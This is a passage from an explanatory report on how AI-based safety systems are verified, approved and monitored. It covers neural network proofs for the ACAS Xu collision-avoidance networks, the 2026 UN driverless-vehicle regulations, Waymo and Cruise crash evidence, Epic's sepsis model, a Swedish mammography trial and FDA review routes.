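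We can prove that s never exceeds 8 by checking each mode. The first neuron always passes x on because x is never negative, so only the second neuron needs to be split into cases. When x is at most 3, the second neuron outputs zero, so s = 2x, which is at most 6. When x is above 3, it outputs x − 3, so s = x + 3, which is at most 8. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many values x can take, whereas testing a thousand values would confirm the limit only for those thousand.

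Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, and therefore up to 2^300 combinations of modes, about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoided checking most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when the search required it. It searched for an input that would violate a property, and proved the property if it could show that no such input existed. One property was that a network never rates "no alert" as the best option when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. It found a violation of another property, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Some queries ran for hours and a few never finished.

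Verification has become much faster in the nearly ten years since. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang et al., 2018) reported a tool that was on average about 200 times as fast on problems of this kind. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark in an annual verification competition, where the leading programs settle nearly all the queries within minutes. Verifiers can now also handle far larger networks, though usually for simpler properties.

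Faster proofs still did not show whether the aircraft would collide. A property of the network concerns one piece of advice at one moment, but in flight each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next input, for a minute or more. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined proofs about the network with a calculation of every path the aircraft could take. They proved that some simplified systems modelled on ACAS X were safe, but found that looser assumptions about how aircraft manoeuvre could bring back potentially unsafe encounters. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies in a straight line. By then, formal-methods researchers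 had spent five years proving properties of those same networks. The finding concerns a research prototype, and the published industry standard for ACAS Xu keeps the tables.

A proof can also fail when the network runs on a real computer, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed inputs on which networks violated properties that a verifier had reported as proven. An aircraft developer must therefore either use a proof that accounts for the installed processor's arithmetic or separately bound the error that rounding introduces.

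One response is to rely on the network only where the proof succeeds. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid in which networks handle most situations and the equipment falls back on parts of the original table where the networks and the table might disagree. This saves less memory than using networks alone, but it keeps a trusted reference for the difficult cases. A vision system has no table to fall back on and no written specification to prove, so verifiers mostly prove narrower statements, such as that no small change in brightness will alter the network's answer on a particular image.

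## Driverless vehicles: the 2026 UN rules and the American alternative

Unlike aircraft equipment, which needs government approval before it flies, a driverless car needs no federal approval to go on the road in the United States, provided it meets federal safety standards. Those standards do not cover the driving software. In Europe and Japan, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, but until 2026 these authorities shared rules only for narrow functions such as automated lane-keeping.

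On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two instruments on automated driving systems. These systems are hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task continuously, though some still need a person who can take over when asked.

### Approval by governments and certification by makers

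UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty on type approval. Under type approval, a manufacturer takes its evidence to a national authority, which examines the documents, audits the company and may test a vehicle. One approval then covers every vehicle of that type. Other treaty countries that apply the regulation accept the approval without repeating the checks, so a van approved in the Netherlands could go on sale in Japan.

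Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also suits countries without type approval, including the United States. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the technical requirements are the same, but each country writes them into its own law and chooses who checks compliance. Under American law, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and order a recall. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that NHTSA's standards are mainly designed around human-driven vehicles.

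Neither instrument requires the United States to change anything. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 treaty is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of a new global regulation, or to give written notice of why it has decided it cannot. China's delegate described a national regulation that is based on the UN draft but more detailed, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a website that collects vehicle-regulation documents.

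Regulation 185 is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives a date consistent with this timeline, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave one about a month after the vote.

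Mutual recognition saves makers much repeated work, but it also means that the most lenient authority's approval counts everywhere. This matters more for driverless systems than for headlamps, because approving a driverless system takes so much judgement. The forum has set up a workshop to help authorities apply the rules consistently, and is preparing a guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs lists the document for adoption in March 2027, so the first applications may arrive before it is final.

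### What the manufacturer must supply

The first requirement is for the manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to find and control risks throughout a vehicle's life. If the maker of the delivery van changes its camera supplier, for example, the system should determine who analyses the effect on the obstacle detector, which tests the engineers repeat, and who can stop the release. Authorities audit this system as well as the vehicle.

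The second is a safety case for the driving system itself. It has to define the operational design domain, including how the conditions depend on one another. The van might be fit for 30 miles an hour on a dry street but only 20 in rain, so a list that gave "rain" and "30 miles an hour" as separate permitted conditions would be wrong. The case must show that the system handles ordinary traffic, critical situations such as a car cutting in, and its own failures. When the system cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition, usually a controlled stop.

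The overall benchmark is that the system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the draft guidance uses this driver as a general comparator, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison, and favours no single approach. One manufacturer could compare crash rates, and another could model how quickly an attentive driver would brake in each scenario. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective measurement criteria.

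### Harm without a broken part

Two industry standards help engineers find the hazards that a safety case must cover, each for a different type of cause.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a corrupted memory cell, a short circuit or a programming mistake. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where they could occur, and how easily the driver could avoid them. The target for the strictest grade, D, is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. A hazard in a driverless van can't get a lower grade for being easy to avoid, because there is no driver to correct a mistake.

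Now suppose two workers carry a sheet of plywood across the street in front of the van. The camera lens is clean, the processor calculates correctly, and the software does what its developers trained it to do. But the training data included no people mostly hidden behind a board, so the detector classifies the plywood as a roadside sign and the van does not brake. A second processor, a normal defence under ISO 26262, would not help because it would calculate the same wrong answer.

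ISO 21448 covers this case. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm that arises because a function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as the plywood, and then improve the function or restrict its use. They might add lidar, collect images of people carrying large objects, or have the van slow down for anything that moves across its path. They then test the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones, though in an open world that search has no natural end. Critical Software's *The safety and security standard landscape concerning ADAS and ADS* also lists a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, specifically on AI and machine learning in road vehicles.

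### Tests, simulation and pass marks

The UN rules require evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage. Track tests use a real vehicle under controlled conditions, and road tests expose it to unscripted traffic. Under the draft guidance, the manufacturer should analyse the root cause of any crash during testing. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the problem.

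A simulated result is only as reliable as the model that produced it. The last round of amendments before the vote included a duty to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of linked programs that model the vehicle, its sensors and the surrounding traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under the draft described in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), authorities judge whether the test environments are suitable and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

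The usual way to establish a simulator's credibility is to run the same scenario in simulation and on a track. Suppose the van detects a dummy pedestrian on a wet track at night from about 40 metres, but the simulated van detects it from 60. The simulator may be reproducing the rain but not the glare from the wet road. Its results for wet nights would be useless until the engineers fixed the model, even if it matched the track on dry days. The manufacturer would have to record wet nights as a limitation and get evidence about them elsewhere.

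An authority can also run its own confirmatory tests, choosing scenarios inside the design domain, at its edge or outside it. The draft guidance allows these tests to be virtual, within the capability of the toolchain. If the authority uses the manufacturer's toolchain, however, a flaw in it would affect both the original result and the check.

The rules set few pass/fail thresholds. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The rules include some numerical requirements, such as that the data recorder keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, but they set no minimum number of scenarios or maximum acceptable crash rate.

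The explanation of how to test whether people take back control when the vehicle signals them to used to refer to numbers of users and statistical methods for choosing a sample size. GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafters deleted those references in April 2026, although another passage still encourages manufacturers to explain how many participants they chose. If 20 people all take over successfully, the zero-failure rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 14 per cent of users would fail. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 successful takeovers without a failure.

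There are good reasons not to fix every threshold, since the same regulation covers minibuses and heavy lorries, and developers may train only for a published test. Authorities still need a way to reach the same decision on the same evidence. The United Kingdom reported in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. The draft guidance mentions ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratory competence and impartiality, but does not require the test organisation to be accredited under it.

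### Reports from the road

After approval, the manufacturer must notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant ones, and report periodically on broader trends. Reportable occurrences include more than crashes, which makes sense because serious crashes are too rare to give early warning.

The European Commission has been looking for warning signs that occur more often. In October 2026 it presented an analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 data set. One candidate was the distance to the vehicle ahead. When a crash and a stretch of normal driving were picked at random, this measure ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time (a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

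That is useful for comparing fleets or software versions but not for spotting individual crashes. A measure of this quality might catch 80 per cent of crashes while flagging 20 per cent of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ended in a crash, the measure would raise about 2,000 false alarms for each crash. SHRP2 recorded human drivers, so someone still has to check whether the same signs precede crashes when software is driving.

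Software updates are a harder problem because retraining a network can change its behaviour everywhere, yet requiring a new approval for every update would delay all updates, including safety fixes. The Netherlands proposed in October that manufacturers run an audited AI management system covering data, training, validation and changes, so that authorities would not need to re-approve each updated model. This is practical if the audit includes strong tests of each new version. If it covers only procedures, an authority could approve one model and later find a substantially different one on the road.

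Japan has raised a related concern about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. These systems adapt flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but without separate modules for perception and planning, investigators have trouble finding the cause of a crash or even reproducing it. Governments plan to consider this in a second phase of work, which starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and should produce proposals by January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, sensibly calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

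### What Cruise left out

In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA has since 2021 required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. Before that, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to tell it. The facts in the required reports still come from the companies.

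On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and, as programmed, began to pull over out of traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. This was mainly the kind of failure that ISO 21448 addresses, because the pull-over function worked as designed in a situation where it was dangerous.

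Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued Cruise's driverless permits, said that the company had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had meant to rely on the full video to show what happened, that connection problems had interrupted it in some meetings, and that staff had not pointed out the dragging.

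California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a settlement with federal prosecutors, it also admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The penalties show that a regulator can punish a misleading report once it discovers the truth, but they do not help it make that discovery. The decisive evidence was in the car's recordings, and regulators depended on Cruise to show and explain them. The UN data-recording rule would help if authorities obtained the recording itself, because a company can leave something out of a summary or misunderstand its own crash.

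### From independent assessment to performance standards

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP (the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program), a voluntary programme that would have brought American practice closer to the UN model while leaving self-certification in place. Participating companies would have given the agency much more information about their operations, and independent assessors would have examined their safety cases and safety management. The assessments could have drawn on industry standards such as UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products. Because the programme was voluntary, the companies with the weakest evidence could have stayed out.

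NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2026 and has put more emphasis on performance standards. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced A2SCEND (also known as ASCEND), a three-year, $5 million consortium run with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia. Experts will gather data for the first American performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA wants to use these as a single national standard in place of differing state rules.

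The choice has a legal reason as well as a political one. American vehicle standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle before certifying it and NHTSA can later repeat the test and get the same result. A requirement to stop for a dummy pedestrian from a given speed and distance, in given light, fits that system, but a requirement to present a convincing safety case does not fit easily, because two competent assessors may disagree. However, any fixed list of tests leaves out the plywood problem, and developers can tune their software to the list once it is public. Varying the scenarios, or keeping some of them secret, would reduce such tuning but make it harder for manufacturers to certify their own vehicles.

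Until the standards exist, the amount of federal review depends largely on the shape of the vehicle.

| Vehicle | Who decides before deployment | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| Under UN Regulation 185 | A government approval authority | The company's safety management, the safety case and test evidence |
| American, meeting all federal standards | The manufacturer | Brakes, lights, crash protection and so on, but not the driving software |
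| American, exempt from some standards | NHTSA | Whether the exemption meets the legal conditions, and on what terms |

Zoox, a robotaxi company, needed an exemption because its purpose-built vehicle does not meet all the standards. NHTSA has allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under terms the agency can tighten or relax as the technology changes. This is a sensible way to supervise software that keeps changing. But a company that puts equally untested software into an ordinary car with a steering wheel and mirrors avoids the process, even though the software may pose the greater risk.

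NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. Proposed chapters include safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and validation methods, and the comment period runs until July 2027. In July 2026 the agency issued a letter on driverless vehicles at emergency scenes. A car that blocks a fire engine can do serious harm without a collision, so a crash-reporting order would not cover it. The UN draft guidance is more specific. It calls for strategies for responding to police and other road-safety staff who use lights, sirens, speech or signs to tell a vehicle to pull over, give way or avoid a road. A manufacturer may use remote staff to respond.

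NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described the policy as a balance between removing unnecessary barriers and enforcing the law strongly while the agency develops performance requirements. The agency also argues that fixed conditions quickly go out of date as a service expands from a small, slow operation to a large one. Consumer Reports accepts much of the UN framework but wants someone other than the manufacturer to assess safety cases, warning that they could otherwise become unreviewed self-attestations. It also wants states and cities to keep their powers, because their officials deal with driverless cars around schools and first responders.

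Consumer Reports has the stronger case on independent review, because self-certification works only with an objective standard, and none yet exists for driverless software. NHTSA is right that case-by-case review is slow. A temporary requirement for outside assessment, phased out as performance standards are adopted, would address both concerns, though it would take an act of Congress or an agency rule.

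### What crash rates can show

Driverless cars have travelled far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. A peer-reviewed comparison led by Waymo's own safety researchers, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis had driven with nobody behind the wheel, up to the end of January that year. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports companies file with NHTSA, and matched the human benchmark to the same cities and similar types of road and vehicle.

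Waymo's robotaxis had significantly lower rates than the human benchmark of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was at junctions, where collisions with other vehicles that led to an injury were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and those that deployed an airbag were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98). The researchers found no significant increase in any of the 11 types of crash they examined. Waymo's later updates used similar methods and covered 127 million miles by September 2025, with about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark.

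Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human-driven vehicles, and found 88 per cent fewer for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Waymo co-wrote this study too, but claims are useful evidence because the people making them have no reason to hide a crash.

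Outsiders can check part of this, because NHTSA publishes the crash reports and the data on human drivers come largely from public records. They cannot check the mileage, which Waymo supplies, or whether the company reported every minor contact. They also lack data on near misses, help from remote staff, and the miles driven by each version of the software.

Some of these gaps matter more than others. If Waymo had driven only half the miles it reported, its rate of injury crashes at junctions would double, and the reduction would fall from 96 to 92 per cent. Errors in mileage therefore cannot explain the result. Missing crash reports could distort the figures for minor collisions more than those for serious injuries, which usually involve police, hospitals or insurers. In June 2025 NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some crashes that had rarely led to follow-up, so counts of minor crashes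 before and after that date are not directly comparable.

The choice of benchmark is a bigger issue. The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whereas the UN rules use a competent and careful driver as the benchmark. If average drivers had four injury crashes per million miles and careful drivers had two, a system with three would beat the average and still fail the UN test. Waymo's injury crash rate is far enough below the average that it would probably pass on that measure, but a company only slightly better than average could not argue that it would pass.

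Deaths remain much harder to assess. By RAND's calculation, 127 million miles is less than half the distance needed to demonstrate a human-level death rate, even with no deaths. An average also cannot reveal a rare, dangerous behaviour. Before its October 2023 crash, Cruise announced that its cars had fewer than half as many collisions as human drivers over their first million driverless miles. That may have been true, but nobody could tell from it that the cars might pull over with a person underneath.

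Waymo's results also apply only to Waymo's system, on the kinds of roads where it has operated. If a competitor publishes crashes without miles, regulators have almost nothing to compare, because 20 crashes in 2 million miles is a rate 20 times as high as 20 crashes in 40 million. Consumer Reports has asked NHTSA to collect the miles driven with the system engaged, along with whether the vehicle had left its design domain and whether remote staff were involved. Companies already record their mileage, so reporting it would cost them little, and NHTSA could then calculate crash rates for every operator.

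## Hospitals: testing medical AI before and after it is sold

A hospital can check medical AI against what happened to patients, much as researchers checked Waymo's cars against what happened on the road, because its records contain both the software's predictions and the patients' later diagnoses. One product had been out for three years, and hundreds of American hospitals were already using it, when outside researchers published what they described as the first independent check of it.

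### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score and updates it every 15 minutes. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and converts the total into a risk. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

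In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 per cent. The table scales their results to 1,000 patients, counting each stay as one patient.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
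|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a test flags, here 22 out of 66, or 33 per cent. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease that the test does not flag, here 775 out of 934, or 83 per cent. Only 22 of the 181 alerts were right, about 12 per cent, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. When the model raised no alert, it was right 95 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 93 per cent for a model that never raised an alert.

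Staff also learned little from most of the correct alerts. Across the whole study, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. It raised alerts during 6,971 hospital stays, or about 38 stays for each of those patients.

These figures depend on the score at which the hospital chooses to raise an alert, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. Like the European Commission's score for crash warning signs, the AUC measures how often the model ranks a bad case above a normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63. Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

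Calibration, which is separate from the AUC, is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If the model had given each of the 181 flagged patients in the table a 30 per cent risk, it would have predicted 54 cases among them, when only 22 occurred. Halving every score would lower the prediction to about 27 but leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Wong, Otles and colleagues found both poor calibration and a poor AUC, and rescaling the scores could not have improved the AUC.

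### Why Epic's figures were better

The two sets of figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that supports this explanation. Given only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance.

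Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but did not use the definition that matters to patients. In the first section's terms, the model may have passed verification but failed validation.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a low alert threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That point is fair, although a hospital has to weigh it against the 38 alerts per patient. The threshold argument is weaker, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of cases the model missed, which was already two-thirds. Changing the threshold also cannot raise the model's AUC of 0.63.

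Epic released a new version in August 2022, with a more flexible type of model and the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also adjust it using their own past data. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic started work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study cannot have prompted it. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the original.

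### One model in four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. It performed better than the old version in all four, but its performance varied widely between them. To compare the sites, the researchers found, for each one, the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

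| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 per cent of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The last column also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had a third as many false alarms per patient without sepsis as Oregon, but its alerts were right less often because a smaller share of its patients had sepsis.

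The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, which are specialist centres with sicker patients. It is probably better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop during a long stay. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that, across nine hospitals, the old version also did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

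Even the new figures somewhat overstate the model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would cut the model's sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 per cent. Staff who wanted to catch sepsis within the next 12 hours would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts per case.

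A model's results at a single hospital can also change over time. In April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the old model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. A test before purchase could not have predicted that, so hospitals need to monitor a model in use even if it has passed a good local test. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without doing any validation of their own.

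### The Swedish mammography trial

These sepsis studies compared predictions with records, and none measured whether the alerts saved lives. This kind of comparison is fairly cheap, but it cannot show what clinicians do with a prediction or whether patients benefit. A randomised trial can show both, and Swedish researchers have completed a large one on breast cancer screening.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this usual procedure or one supported by a commercial AI system. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10,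 as Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* describes.

The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening round, or within two years. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
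| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The workload figures, which amount to 44 per cent fewer readings, come from an earlier report on the trial by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues. Because the AI procedure uses less of the radiologists' time, the researchers set out to show only that it was not much worse. They decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The procedure therefore passed narrowly, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

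The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited from the additional detections. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Together with the sensitivities, those counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help, but some might never have caused harm. Of the additional cases, 23 were in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

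The trial tested one AI system in one country and did not measure deaths. The procedure saves work because Sweden has two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the procedure would save little or no work there.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence than most medical AI has, because the trial tested the radiologists as well as the software. If they had trusted the AI too much and overlooked cancers it did not mark, the results would have included those mistakes. Public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial, which took almost five years from the first enrolment to the final result. A manufacturer that has to wait that long before selling anything may run out of money, and its software may have changed several times by then.

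### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices with more than minimal risk before they go on sale, and it counts some software as a device. Its list of AI devices reached 1,614 in September 2026, and none used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, broke the list down by the three routes to market.

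| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to it | 1,553 |
| De Novo | No comparable device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence | 40 |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical studies | 21 |

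Under 510(k), the maker of a program that detects bleeding in brain scans would name an earlier program with the same purpose. It would then show that its own program is as safe and effective, typically by running it on stored scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating trials for small improvements. But the earlier program may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still earlier one, so a series of devices can all rest on weak evidence.

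Public summaries of that evidence often omit basic details. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered the FDA's summaries for 691 devices. Almost half gave no study design, more than half gave no sample size, and six described a randomised trial. Where a summary did give a sample size, the median was 300. If 7 per cent of 300 patients had the disease, the test would include 21 sick patients. A device that caught 19 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 90 per cent, but the true figure could be from about 70 to 99 per cent. Makers often include more sick patients to avoid this problem, but that makes it harder to estimate how many alerts will be false in ordinary use.

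Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, they linked three to registered trials. They found the trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some that began after clearance, but a small undercount would still leave nearly all the devices without a registered trial. Not every device needs a trial that measures patient outcomes. Software that only measures the volume of the heart faster, for example, can reasonably rely on accuracy tests.

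It is less clear whether weak evidence leads to unsafe products. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6 per cent of those with one. The type of device may explain part of this gap, since companies recalled 12 per cent of products that combined software with hardware but only 2 per cent of software-only products. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the link between clinical evidence and recalls was uncertain. Recalls also reveal only the problems that somebody noticed, and a hospital may never notice that a program misses one tumour in five.

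### Updating a model within agreed limits

Updates to medical AI pose the same problem as updates to driverless vehicles. The FDA addresses it with the predetermined change control plan. The agency reviews the plan along with the original device, and the maker can then release the agreed updates without a new submission. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects on safety and performance. Makers can use these plans on all three routes to market.

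For example, the maker of a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might plan to retrain it each year with images from new scanners. Its plan could require each new version to reach 90 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity on sequestered test data, both overall and for every type of scanner. Only a version that met all these limits could go straight to hospitals. If the maker wanted the program to detect pneumonia as well, that change would fall outside the plan and need a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling and quality systems and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission.

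Each new version therefore has to pass a test that the regulator has already agreed to, which an audit of the company's procedures alone would not ensure. If the plan compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of one percentage point, ten updates could reduce sensitivity by ten points, so the limits should be measured against the version that the FDA originally reviewed. The maker also needs fresh test data from time to time, because if it tries 20 candidate versions on the same images and releases the best, that version's score will be partly luck.

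Only about 10 per cent of the AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025 had one of these plans, according to IntuitionLabs. A plan covers only changes that the maker chooses to make to the device, so it does not help when the patients change, as they did at Michigan during the pandemic.

### Hospital software that needs no FDA review

Epic's original sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Congress had removed some medical software from the legal definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and it is still hard to tell which software counts as a device.

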